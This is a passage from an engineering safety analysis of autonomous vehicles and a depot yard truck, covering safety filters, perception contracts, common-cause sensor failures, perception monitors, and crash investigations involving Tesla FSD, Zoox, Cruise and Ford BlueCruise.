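Another limit is that the checker steps in only when an obstacle is missing from the detector's list. If the list contains a person labelled "trolley", the checker does nothing. Bansal and colleagues include the Tempe crash among the cases that motivated their design, but their checker would probably not have braked for Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's software had her on its list for more than five seconds and kept mispredicting her path.

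In all the industries discussed at a 2024 seminar of safety engineers and researchers, guarding learned components with conventional ones seemed a promising way to gain confidence in safety. The seminar report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), adds that this gives up much of the advantage of machine learning, which is its ability to handle situations nobody programmed. That loss is acceptable for a brake, because the truck still uses learned perception to find and couple trailers, and the conventional part decides only whether it may keep moving.

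### A filter that keeps the truck in a safe set

A safety filter changes commands instead of vetoing them. It relies on a control invariant set, a set of states that contains no unsafe state and from which at least one available command always keeps the machine inside the set. For the truck approaching a standing person, let d be the distance to the person, v the speed, t the delay, a the braking deceleration and m the margin. Then define:

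B = d − m − v·t − v²/(2a)

The safe set is every combination of distance and speed for which B is zero or more. At 20 km/h, B reaches zero when the person is about 10 metres away. The filter calculates what the planner's command would do to B. If B stays positive, the command passes unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes the closest command that keeps the truck in the set. In a common version, the control barrier function, the filter also limits how fast B may fall:

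dB/dt ≥ −k·B, where k is a positive constant

The truck has to approach the edge of the set more slowly as it gets closer, so it slows early and smoothly instead of stopping hard. This suits a truck carrying a load.

The filter needs the person's position and speed, the truck's speed, and its true braking ability on that day's tarmac. The proof that the truck stays in the set assumes these values are all correct. If d comes from the learned detector and the detector has missed the person, the filter passes every command as if nobody were there.

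In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) measured how much a guarantee of this kind depends on perception. They simulated a car following another car in its lane in 54 scenarios, which combined three road layouts, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. When the simulator gave the controllers the true positions, all 54 runs were safe. When a learned object detector and a learned lane detector supplied the positions, only the 9 runs under clear skies were safe, and all 45 in rain and fog ended in a collision or a lane departure. The five bad-weather settings were deliberately extreme, so 45 out of 54 isn't a realistic failure rate. But the controllers were identical in both sets of runs, so perception accounts for the whole difference.

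### How wrong perception may be

A perception contract states how large perception errors can be before the machine leaves its safe set. Let x be the true state, e the conditions such as weather and light, and h(x, e) what perception reports. The contract M assigns to each true state a set of permitted reports, M(x), and has to meet two requirements:

- Conformance: in all the conditions covered, the actual report h(x, e) is in M(x).
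- Correctness: if the machine is in the safe set and acts on any report in M(x), it stays in the safe set.

For example, the yard truck at 20 km/h has to start braking by the time a standing person is 10 metres away. If the software brakes as soon as the reported distance falls to 15 metres, the contract can permit the detector to overestimate the distance by up to 5 metres. The designer can then test whether the detector ever exceeds that limit. Other researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping and the automated landing of a drone.

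A contract of this kind helps at the design stage, but a moving machine has no access to its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse to calculate, for each report, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were the real one. If the reported distance is 15 metres and the true distance could be anywhere from 10 to 16, the car acts as if it were 10.

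They learned these sets by training a Bayesian neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and reports, recorded while a car drove for three hours in simulation in 20 kinds of weather. The network gives a slightly different answer each time it runs, so repeated runs produce a range of possible states.

This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the nine clear-weather scenarios stayed safe. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not avoid danger just by driving very slowly.

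Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to the learned sets, which did not always contain the true state. The safety proof requires the sets to contain it 100% of the time, but on test data they did so 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller also seems to matter. With the same roads, weather and perception, one controller was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios and another in only 6.

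The method works much better for misjudged distances than for missed people. If the detector sometimes misses a person 3 metres ahead, then a person could be there whenever it reports "nobody ahead". A truck that always acted on the riskiest state consistent with that report would never move. To drive at all, it needs another source of evidence that the path is clear, one that doesn't fail when the detector does.

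### One cause, two failures

Suppose the depot fits a laser scanner that misses one encounter in 10,000, and the truck drives slowly enough to stop within the scanner's range. The detector misses 6 encounters a year. If the scanner's misses are independent of the detector's, both will miss 6 × 1/10,000, or 0.0006, encounters a year, which is below the target of 0.001 without a fence.

Now suppose that 5% of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer when the truck is already too close. In general:

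unprotected encounters per year = N × p × [c + (1 − c) × q]

N is the number of encounters, p is the detector's miss rate, c is the share of those misses whose cause also makes the scanner miss, and q is the scanner's miss rate otherwise. With c at 5%, the result is 0.3 a year, which is 500 times the figure for independent failures and 300 times the target. The table compares this with the fenced yard, where people encounter the truck only 12 times a year.

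| Share of detector misses with a common cause | Shared yard, unprotected encounters a year | Fenced yard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.0006 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.0024 |

A better scanner hardly helps, because even if q were one in a million, the figure for a 5% common cause would still be 0.3. Testing the scanner alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because the common cause only raises its overall miss rate from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000. In the shared yard, the common-cause share would have to be below about one in 15,000, which nobody could credibly claim for two sensors on the same bumper.

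With the fence, the design meets the target at 5%. The fence complements the scanner because a fence doesn't fail in glare or when someone steps out from behind a trailer. The result still depends on the 12 remaining encounters being ordinary. If the detector misses one in ten of them, as it might with kneeling fitters, the figure is 0.06.

### What cameras, lidar and radar have in common

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what can degrade each kind of sensor. The table applies that catalogue to the yard and adds the case of the person behind a trailer.

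| Condition | Camera | Laser scanner or lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Degraded | Little affected | Little affected |
| Low sun | Degraded | Degraded | Little affected |
| Fog | Degraded | Degraded | Much less affected |
| Surfaces that absorb laser light | Little affected | Degraded | Little affected |
| Metal surfaces nearby | Little affected | Little affected | False echoes |
| Mud on the sensor's cover | Degraded | Degraded | Degraded |
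| Mounting knocked out of line | Degraded | Degraded | Degraded |
| Person behind a trailer | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

A laser scanner helps the truck at night but much less in fog, which impairs the cameras just as badly as darkness does. Radar works in both, but in a yard full of metal trailers it would report many objects that aren't there. A sensor that uses different physics can still be covered in mud, knocked out of position or blocked by a trailer. If a trailer blocks the view, a sensor in a different place is better than a different kind of sensor. For instance, a sensor on a mast could cover the gap between two trailers.

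Possenti and colleagues also describe combined faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, and warn that fault detection can miss these because they can look like ordinary variation in the scene. Their catalogue gives no rates, so a designer can use it to decide where to look for common causes but not to set a value for c.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) separately trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or photographs of objects, then measured how strongly their errors correlated. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the networks always fail together. Networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Using different network designs barely changed this, but training on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66. On the images where both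 networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so agreement between two confident networks is poor evidence that they are right.

Giving the networks different viewpoints helped more. When each of five networks viewed a three-dimensional digit from its own angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. The group also trained networks specifically not to fail together, but pushing the correlation much lower made the individual networks worse.

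If two channels each miss a share p of encounters and their errors have correlation r, the share that both miss is approximately:

r·p + p²

Suppose the depot added a second camera network that also misses one encounter in 1,000. If the two networks failed independently, they would both miss the same encounter 0.006 times a year. With a correlation of 0.6 between their failures, that would rise to 3.6, so the second network would prevent fewer than half of the original 6 misses. At 0.25 the figure would be 1.5, and even at 0.01 it would be 0.07, about 70 times the target. These correlations come from toy tasks in which the networks were wrong far more often than a person detector should be, so they are not suitable for a safety calculation, but they show that designers need evidence before treating two networks as independent.

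Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much test data as proving the whole system's miss rate directly, which removes the main advantage of testing two channels separately. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn against claiming diversity without proof that the channels are dissimilar enough, and list common causes in redundant learned systems as a topic for research. The practical alternative is to list the shared causes, as in the table above, and remove as many as possible.

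### False stops and switched-off scanners

A sensor that stops the truck for any object will also stop it for harmless ones. In his lecture slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo describes a test car with a second perception path that uses lidar and no machine learning. He calls its typical difficulty the "plastic bag" problem. A drifting bag reflects laser light, so the car may brake for it. The learned detector might recognise the bag, but if it were allowed to cancel the stop, it could also cancel a stop for a person it had mistaken for a bag.

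If the yard truck makes 30 false stops a day, at 40 seconds each, it loses 20 minutes of a ten-hour day, or about 3% of its output. Bansal and colleagues report only a small loss of speed from their checker's false detections, but they show this for a single simulated run past one obstacle, which is weak evidence about a yard full of tarpaulins and litter.

The scanner and the detector must each be able to stop the truck alone, so their false stops add up. Braking only when both agree would remove most false stops, but the truck would then fail to brake whenever either device missed someone. This would leave about 6.6 unprotected encounters a year, more than with the detector alone.

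The other remedy is to switch the scanner off, which people do when a deadline is close. If this happens on three of the 300 working days in a year, the truck has no second safeguard for 1% of its encounters. In the shared yard, that alone adds 0.06 unprotected encounters a year, 100 times the figure for a scanner that fails independently and is always on. Uber made a similar choice in Tempe when it delayed emergency braking for a second because of false alarms.

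A designer should therefore treat frequent false stops as a safety defect. To reduce them, the truck can slow down when something enters an outer field and stop only if it enters an inner one. Depot staff can also tie down tarpaulins and keep litter off the route. If a technician has to bypass the scanner, the control system should record the bypass and hold the truck to a crawl, so that switching off the scanner never makes the truck more productive.

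### Cameras alone or mixed sensors

Companies disagree about whether a vehicle needs sensors besides cameras. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, while Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar.

Supporters of camera-only systems point out that people drive by sight, and that cameras are cheap and record enough detail to tell a pedestrian from a post. Each added sensor brings its own false alarms and has to stay aligned and synchronised with the others. Possenti and colleagues list misalignment and timing errors among the faults that degrade the combined output. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which reading to act on. Troubitsyna and colleagues call resolving such disagreements between a learned component and its monitor an open challenge.

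Supporters of mixed sensors reply that better training can't help a network detect a person who doesn't appear in the image. At night or in glare, a camera may record nothing usable, while radar is largely unaffected. Adding more cameras with better networks would leave the same weakness.

Both arguments leave out how the sensors connect to the brakes. The car in the Tempe crash had radar, but one piece of software interpreted the data from all the sensors and got Herzberg's path wrong. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that combining camera, radar and lidar into a single channel makes their coverage overlap but does not make them independent. It raises the alternative of making radar and lidar a separate channel that could drive the vehicle safely without the cameras. A car that combines all three kinds of sensor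 in one channel may be little better protected than a car with only cameras.

The answer also depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop does. On a motorway, braking hard for a false echo can cause a crash, so the car can't brake every time any one sensor reports an obstacle, and the objection about conflicting sensors is serious. In the yard, an unnecessary stop delays the truck by 40 seconds and may shift its load. The truck can stop whenever any sensor reports something in its path, without having to decide which sensor is right, so the case for relying on cameras alone is weak.

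## Detecting degraded perception and reaching a safe state

Fog can blind the yard truck's cameras and its laser scanner at the same time, and both may then fail to trigger a stop. A perception monitor is meant to catch such cases by estimating whether the sensors and the detector are working well enough to find people. If they aren't, the truck slows down or moves to a safe state. The monitor can examine a sensor directly, compare two sensors, use the detector's confidence, or test whether an image resembles the training data.

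### Checking a camera and comparing it with other sensors

Each camera image carries a counter and a time stamp, so simple software can recognise a frozen or delayed picture. It can detect glare by counting overexposed pixels. Mud, fog and a misted lens all blur edges, which software can detect by measuring how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.

These checks take little computation and need no training data, but they are crude. A truck facing the blank white side of a trailer gets an image with few edges and many bright pixels, which looks like a fault. A splash of mud over 1% of the lens barely changes the average over the whole image, yet it can hide a person 25 metres away. Checking the image in small squares makes the mud easier to detect, but it also makes false alarms like the one from the trailer more likely.

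Fixed objects make a better test. If the depot puts marker posts along the route and records their positions on the truck's map, the software can log how far away each post is when the cameras first find it. If that distance is normally 40 metres and today it is 18, the designer can have the truck shorten its assumed detection range for people in proportion, from 25 metres to about 11. The stopping formula then lowers the speed limit from 37 to 22 km/h. The depot would have to test that scaling, because fog may hide a worker in dark clothes sooner than it hides a post. A great advantage of this method is that the truck slows down if the software fails to find a post for any reason, whereas a monitor that has to recognise fog before it acts leaves the truck at full speed whenever it fails.

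To compare sensors, the software checks whether each object that the radar or scanner finds is also on the camera's list, and tracks the share that are missing. A rising share suggests that one sensor has degraded, but doesn't show which one. The comparison fails when the same condition affects both sensors, because two blind sensors will agree if both report an empty yard. A vehicle with only cameras can compare them only with each other, and low sun or dust may affect every camera that faces the same way.

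### Why a model can be confidently wrong

The detector already attaches a score to each box, so it seems natural to slow the truck when the scores are low. The network computes a raw value z for "person" and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When a detector misses a person, it often outputs no box for them, so there is no confidence score to check. Even with no score threshold, the best detector in the European street comparison missed some pedestrians. A detector can return the same empty list for a foggy yard full of people as for an empty yard.

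High scores are also unreliable, because they reflect distance from the boundary between "person" and "not a person", which means little where there were no training images. Many networks are made of linear pieces, so if an input moves far enough from the training data in one direction, z, the value the formula converts into a score, eventually changes in proportion to the distance. A z of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a z of 6 gives 0.998, so the score can approach certainty where there was no training data. Pixel values have limits, so a real image can't go arbitrarily far, but nothing in the formula moves the score back towards 0.5 when the input is strange.

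Developers can calibrate a person detector's confidence scores so that about 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 contain a person. This is worth doing, but the scores stay calibrated only in conditions like those in the calibration images. A detector calibrated on clear days may give scores that are far too high in fog.

Another approach is to run several networks, or one network with random variations, and treat a wide spread of answers as a sign of uncertainty. The Bayesian network that Miao and colleagues used works this way, but its ranges did not always contain the true state. Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images tend to share mistakes, so a narrow spread is weak evidence that the answer is right.

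### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection tests the input instead of the answer. A common method takes f, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final output, and measures how far f lies from its average over the training images:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance, which describes how the numbers varied together in training. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly varied. The designer sets an alarm threshold, perhaps the value that 99% of ordinary images stay below. Another method trains a second network to compress and rebuild images, and raises an alarm when the rebuilt image is poor.

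D measures unfamiliarity, which is an imperfect guide to danger. A trailer in new colours may raise the alarm even though the detector finds everyone around it. If the training images included a hundred foggy mornings, D stays low in fog, even though the people in it are still invisible. A worker crouching in an otherwise ordinary yard changes only a small patch of a familiar picture, so D may stay low even if the detector misses them.

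The numbers in f also come from the same network that the monitor is checking. If the detector learned to look for high-visibility vests, f may contain little information about a visitor's dark coat. The monitor will then classify the image as normal for the same reason that the detector misses the visitor.

### False alarms and what a monitor is worth

Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images. If the truck's monitor checks once a second through a ten-hour day, a 5% rate would mean 1,800 false alarms in 36,000 checks. Even a 0.1% rate would mean 36 a day, and if each stopped the truck for 40 seconds, it would stand still for 24 minutes in total.

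The designer can filter out isolated alarms by requiring three in a row. That adds two seconds, during which a truck at 37 km/h covers 21 metres of its 25-metre detection range. Slowing the truck in steps is usually better. A false alarm that holds it to 22 km/h for a minute disrupts work far less than a stop, so the depot can set a more sensitive threshold.

How much protection this buys depends on what causes the misses. Let s be the share of misses with a cause that the monitor can detect, and r the share of those that it catches in time:

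unprotected encounters per year = N × p × (1 − s × r)

If glare, fog and dirt cause half of the truck's 6 misses a year and the monitor catches 90% of those in time, 3.3 misses a year remain. Even a perfect monitor would leave 3, because it only detects degraded images, and the detector can also miss a crouching worker in a clear image.

A monitor helps more when it guards against common causes. In the fenced yard with a scanner, a common-cause share of 20% gave 0.0024 unprotected encounters a year, above the target of 0.001. Suppose fog and dirt account for three-quarters of that share, and the monitor always stops the truck in time when they occur. The share then drops to 5% and unprotected encounters drop to 0.0006 a year, which meets the target.

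### How early the alarm must come

An alarm comes in time only if the truck can finish responding before it reaches the danger. The table shows what each response takes from 37 km/h, assuming, as before, a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s². A remote supervisor is also assumed to need 10 seconds to understand the scene and press stop.

| Response | Time needed | Distance covered | What still has to work |
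|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 20 km/h | 2.1 seconds | 18 metres | Brakes, and perception at shorter range |
| Stop in place | 3.9 seconds | 23 metres | Brakes |
| Drive at 10 km/h to a bay 60 metres ahead | 17 seconds | 60 metres | Brakes, steering, and perception all the way |
| Alert the supervisor and keep going until told to stop | 14 seconds | 126 metres | Brakes, the radio link, and the supervisor |

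Stopping in place depends on the fewest things. Pulling over takes the longest, and the truck has to navigate using perception that has just become doubtful.

If a fog bank cuts the detection range to 10 metres, the truck must enter it at 20 km/h or slower, so the monitor must recognise the fog at least 18 metres before its edge. A blur check that reacts only inside the fog is too late. Marker posts further ahead can give earlier notice. Low sun is easier to anticipate, because software can calculate the sun's height and bearing from the clock and slow the truck before it turns west, without examining any image. Dirt usually builds up over hours, which leaves more time to respond, unless the truck drives through a puddle.

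The supervisor's row is so long because the truck keeps its speed while a person works out what to do. If the truck braked when the alarm went off, the supervisor would only have to decide when it may move again. A monitor that slows the machine by itself is a protective device. If it only alerts someone, it is part of a procedural safeguard, and people vary widely in how fast and how well they take over.

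### Late alerts in Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes the car while a human driver supervises. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

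NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened this stage of the investigation, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one fatal. It concerns FSD's degradation detection system, which Tesla developed when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the alert was missing or late. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

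The monitor and the perception it was meant to check therefore failed together. The public documents don't explain why, but in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the training data and classification thresholds of two versions of what Tesla calls its "vision failsafe". The monitor thus appears to be a trained model too, and it would share the usual weaknesses of one, which may be why it failed.

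Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after the company reported the crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and even if the update had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened.

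The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail in ordinary conditions and that its alerts can come too late to help. They can't be used to compare FSD with human drivers, who also crash in fog and glare, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the 3.2 million vehicles drove on FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

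The questions in NHTSA's July letter would be good ones for anyone buying a perception monitor to ask. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after the view is first obscured, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system disengages. It also asks for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses.

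Another question concerns a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This change matters much more if the driver has to act than if the car always slows down by itself. FSD does sometimes change its own behaviour. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions* (2025) describes a tester's drive in a downpour during which the car capped its own speed and never displayed the degraded message. This is one drive reported on an enthusiast site, and the car displayed a message about "poor road conditions", so it may have been reacting to the wet surface. The agency has asked Tesla what braking, slowing or steering the car does before it hands over control. However, its definition of the alleged defect mentions only detecting the degraded state and warning the driver, so a car that did both on time could still drive into fog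 at full speed without having the defect.

Tesla has also pointed to better cameras. NHTSA notes that in April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. Even if this works, it probably won't help as much with fog or dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the lens. In its letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", but the document isn't public, and its title alone is poor evidence about radar.

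Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, the design of the alerts and the reduction of false braking. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or that the investigation had closed, so the defect remains an allegation.

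### Where standing still is dangerous

In the depot, the truck can stop almost anywhere and cause nothing worse than a queue. Elsewhere, stopping can be more dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two fatal collisions in October 2025, one in Arizona and one in Florida, in which a Tesla stopped in the middle of a freeway at night and another vehicle hit it. Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports suggesting that driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of impact. This doesn't establish why the cars stopped, so the crashes are evidence of the danger of stopping in a live lane, but not of how well any monitor worked.

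On a motorway, slowing gradually and moving to the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping abruptly. But it requires working perception for much longer, so the alarm for degraded perception has to come earlier. A designer who can't guarantee an early alarm should keep the machine off motorways in weather that might degrade its perception.

A truck must not stop on a rail crossing, because a train can't steer around it. If the depot had a siding, the truck should check its perception before the crossing and enter only if it can see enough room to get clear of the rails on the far side. Once on the rails, it should keep crawling forward until it is off them, with the scanner still active, even if an alarm sounds. The designer can mark on the truck's map every place where it must not stop and put the check ahead of each one. The same approach works for fire lanes and the space in front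 of emergency exits.

Emergency scenes are harder because no map shows them. In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of these cars entering active scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to smoke, flares and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448, and said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

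Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was then investigating an incident from 20 June. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software in all 105 affected vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

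The robotaxi stopped only after entering the scene, where firefighters might have been walking or needed the space. Backing out required a person, a working link and a clear path behind the car. Stopping before the smoke would have required none of these, so the alarm should have come some metres earlier.

Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. It first strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then on 15 July released software meant to detect smoke better. The first change narrows the cars' operating limits and doesn't require them to recognise smoke. Zoox's report gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the new software, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem it solves. Steam from a manhole and exhaust on a cold morning look a lot like smoke, and a car that stops for them will block traffic.

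### Moving again after a stop

A stopped machine also needs perception before it sets off. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns an earlier defect in 270 vehicles. In May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox found that below 0.5 metres per second, its software could lose track of someone lying at certain spots next to the vehicle. The company paused all its driverless cars until it had installed a fix.

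A similar gap caused serious harm on 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres. The following month, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed how it responds after a collision.

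Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible, because a car standing in traffic risks a second crash. The flaw was that the car relied on its perception to choose between staying and moving just after a collision had made that perception least trustworthy. Wrongly moving is also far more harmful than wrongly staying. A car that stays put after a scrape blocks a lane for some minutes and may get hit from behind, with its hazard lights on, while one that moves off with a person underneath is almost certain to injure them further. If software moves off whenever it is 99% sure nobody is there, it would still drag one person for every hundred decisions made at that confidence, even if the confidence is accurate, and after a collision it may not be.

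The yard truck should therefore keep its brakes on after any contact, however its software classifies the collision, until someone has walked round it and looked underneath. The remote supervisor shouldn't be able to release it, because the truck's cameras don't show the ground beneath the trailer. Restarting could require a key switch on the truck itself, so that someone has to be there to turn it. The depot would lose perhaps ten minutes each time the truck nudged a pallet.

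## Deciding what warnings, training and operators can be relied on to do

Having someone walk round the yard truck and turn a key before it restarts is a procedural safeguard, because it works only if that person does it. The depot could add others, such as signs at the crossings, training for every dock worker, and a remote supervisor with a stop button. The depot's managers will want to know whether these could be used instead of a fence, since they are all cheaper and quicker to introduce.

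The truck currently has 6 unprotected encounters a year, against a target of 0.001. If training people to keep clear halved those encounters, 3 a year would remain. A supervisor who caught nine in ten of the original 6 would leave 0.6. Both measures together would leave 0.3, still 300 times the target. These success rates are assumptions, and evidence from workplaces and roads suggests they are optimistic.

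### What prevents accidents at work

A 2022 review of 100 studies of workplace accident prevention found that engineering controls, meaning physical changes to equipment or surroundings, reduced injuries more than other approaches did. These controls worked best when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation also worked better than attempts to change how individuals behave.

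Training alone was not effective. One weakness was that safety courses often tried to prevent injuries in general instead of addressing a particular hazard. The reviewers caution that training may still be essential. Programmes that combined several measures had moderate to strong effects, especially when they included engineering controls.

A safety talk protects only people who heard it and remember it, but a fence also protects the visitor who skipped the talk and the agency worker on a first night shift. If the depot runs a course, an hour on where the truck can't detect people is probably more useful than an hour on general yard safety.

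Only 16 of the review's 100 studies were randomised trials, and the evidence on most kinds of measure came from few sources. The search ended in July 2015, so the studies provide little evidence about machines that rely on learned perception. Their injury data support ISO's order of preference but don't give a percentage that a designer could use in the yard truck's calculation.

### Warning the driver or braking the car

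Cars allow a large-scale comparison between systems that only warn a person of danger and systems that also act on it. Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit something, and automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes. In the United States, carmakers and NHTSA pool data on such features in a partnership called PARTS, which the non-profit MITRE runs.

*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, describes the partnership's 2022 study of 2.4 million vehicles involved in crashes in 13 states. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) extended the study to 7.7 million vehicles in 16 states.

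| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning alone | Running into the vehicle ahead | 16% (13 to 20) | Aukema and colleagues |
| Collision warning and automatic braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49% (48 to 50) | Aukema and colleagues |
| Collision warning and automatic braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49% (48 to 50) | MITRE |
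| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a person outside a vehicle | No effect detected | Aukema and colleagues |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a person outside a vehicle | 9% (3 to 14) | MITRE |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | 2% (−1 to 5) | MITRE |
| Lane departure warning and steering assistance | Leaving the road | 5% (3 to 8) | MITRE |

The warning alone cut crashes into a vehicle ahead by 16%, and the warning with automatic braking cut them by 49%. The lane results show the same pattern, but they are much weaker evidence because their intervals overlap. The 2025 study didn't repeat the comparison with collision warning alone, because few newer models have the warning without automatic braking.

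None of these figures comes from an experiment. The analysts didn't know how far each car had driven, so they used the number of times another vehicle hit it from behind as a stand-in, since a car's own front sensors do little to prevent that. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

reduction = 1 − (A₁/B₁) / (A₀/B₀)

A is the number of crashes the feature is meant to prevent, and B is the number of times another vehicle hit the car from behind. Subscript 1 stands for cars with the feature and 0 for cars without it.

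For pedestrian braking, the counts were 4,168 and 290,485 for cars with the feature, and 12,883 and 660,072 for cars without it. The formula gives a reduction of 26%. After the analysts adjusted for differences in drivers, conditions and vehicles, including model year, the reduction fell to 9%. Most of the raw difference therefore came from factors other than the feature, and the result depends heavily on how well the analysts adjusted for them.

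The studies also counted cars that had a feature even if the driver had switched it off. They counted only crashes avoided, so braking that softened an impact did not count as a benefit. MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* lists injury severity among the subjects of the partnership's current research.

Automatic braking also relies on perception, and MITRE found that it prevented fewer crashes into vehicles ahead in the dark and in bad weather. The 9% figure for people outside vehicles is the share of crashes the brake prevented among those the human drivers would not have avoided themselves, so it is not a detection rate. Drivers avoid most pedestrians without help. The yard truck has no driver, and its only protective device is a brake triggered by a person detector, so that brake would also have to prevent the crashes a driver would avoid.

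A warning triggered by the detector fails if the detector misses someone or if the person doesn't respond. If the depot wants a warning for people on foot, a light or sound that is on whenever the truck moves would at least work for a worker the detector has missed. But people will get used to it, and someone wearing ear defenders and facing the other way won't notice it.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

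BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, steers the car and controls its speed. On approved highways, the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two night-time crashes in which neither the car nor the driver braked or steered away.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
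|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75 mph, limit 70 | 72 mph, limit 45 (roadworks) |
| Clear view of the stationary car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if the car ahead blocked the view |
| Driver's eyes in the last 5 seconds | On the road for 1 second in total | Towards the windscreen, but probably on a phone |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
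| Automatic emergency braking | On, did not act | On, did not act |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. (Elsewhere the report gives his total time looking at the road as at most 0.4 seconds, which doesn't match these figures.) None of his glances at the road was long enough for him to work out that the car ahead was standing still.

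A camera on the steering column is supposed to detect when the driver is distracted. Its software treats a driver as distracted after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. It therefore recorded the San Antonio driver as attentive until the impact. Under that rule, a driver could look elsewhere for more than 90% of a journey without getting an alert.

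Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, is stricter. Its requirements include an alert after 3 seconds of looking away, and detection of repeated glances that total 10 seconds within any 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system built to these rules should have alerted him again. Another alert might not have saved anyone, because he had already received two in that half-minute, and each time he looked up and then went back to the screen.

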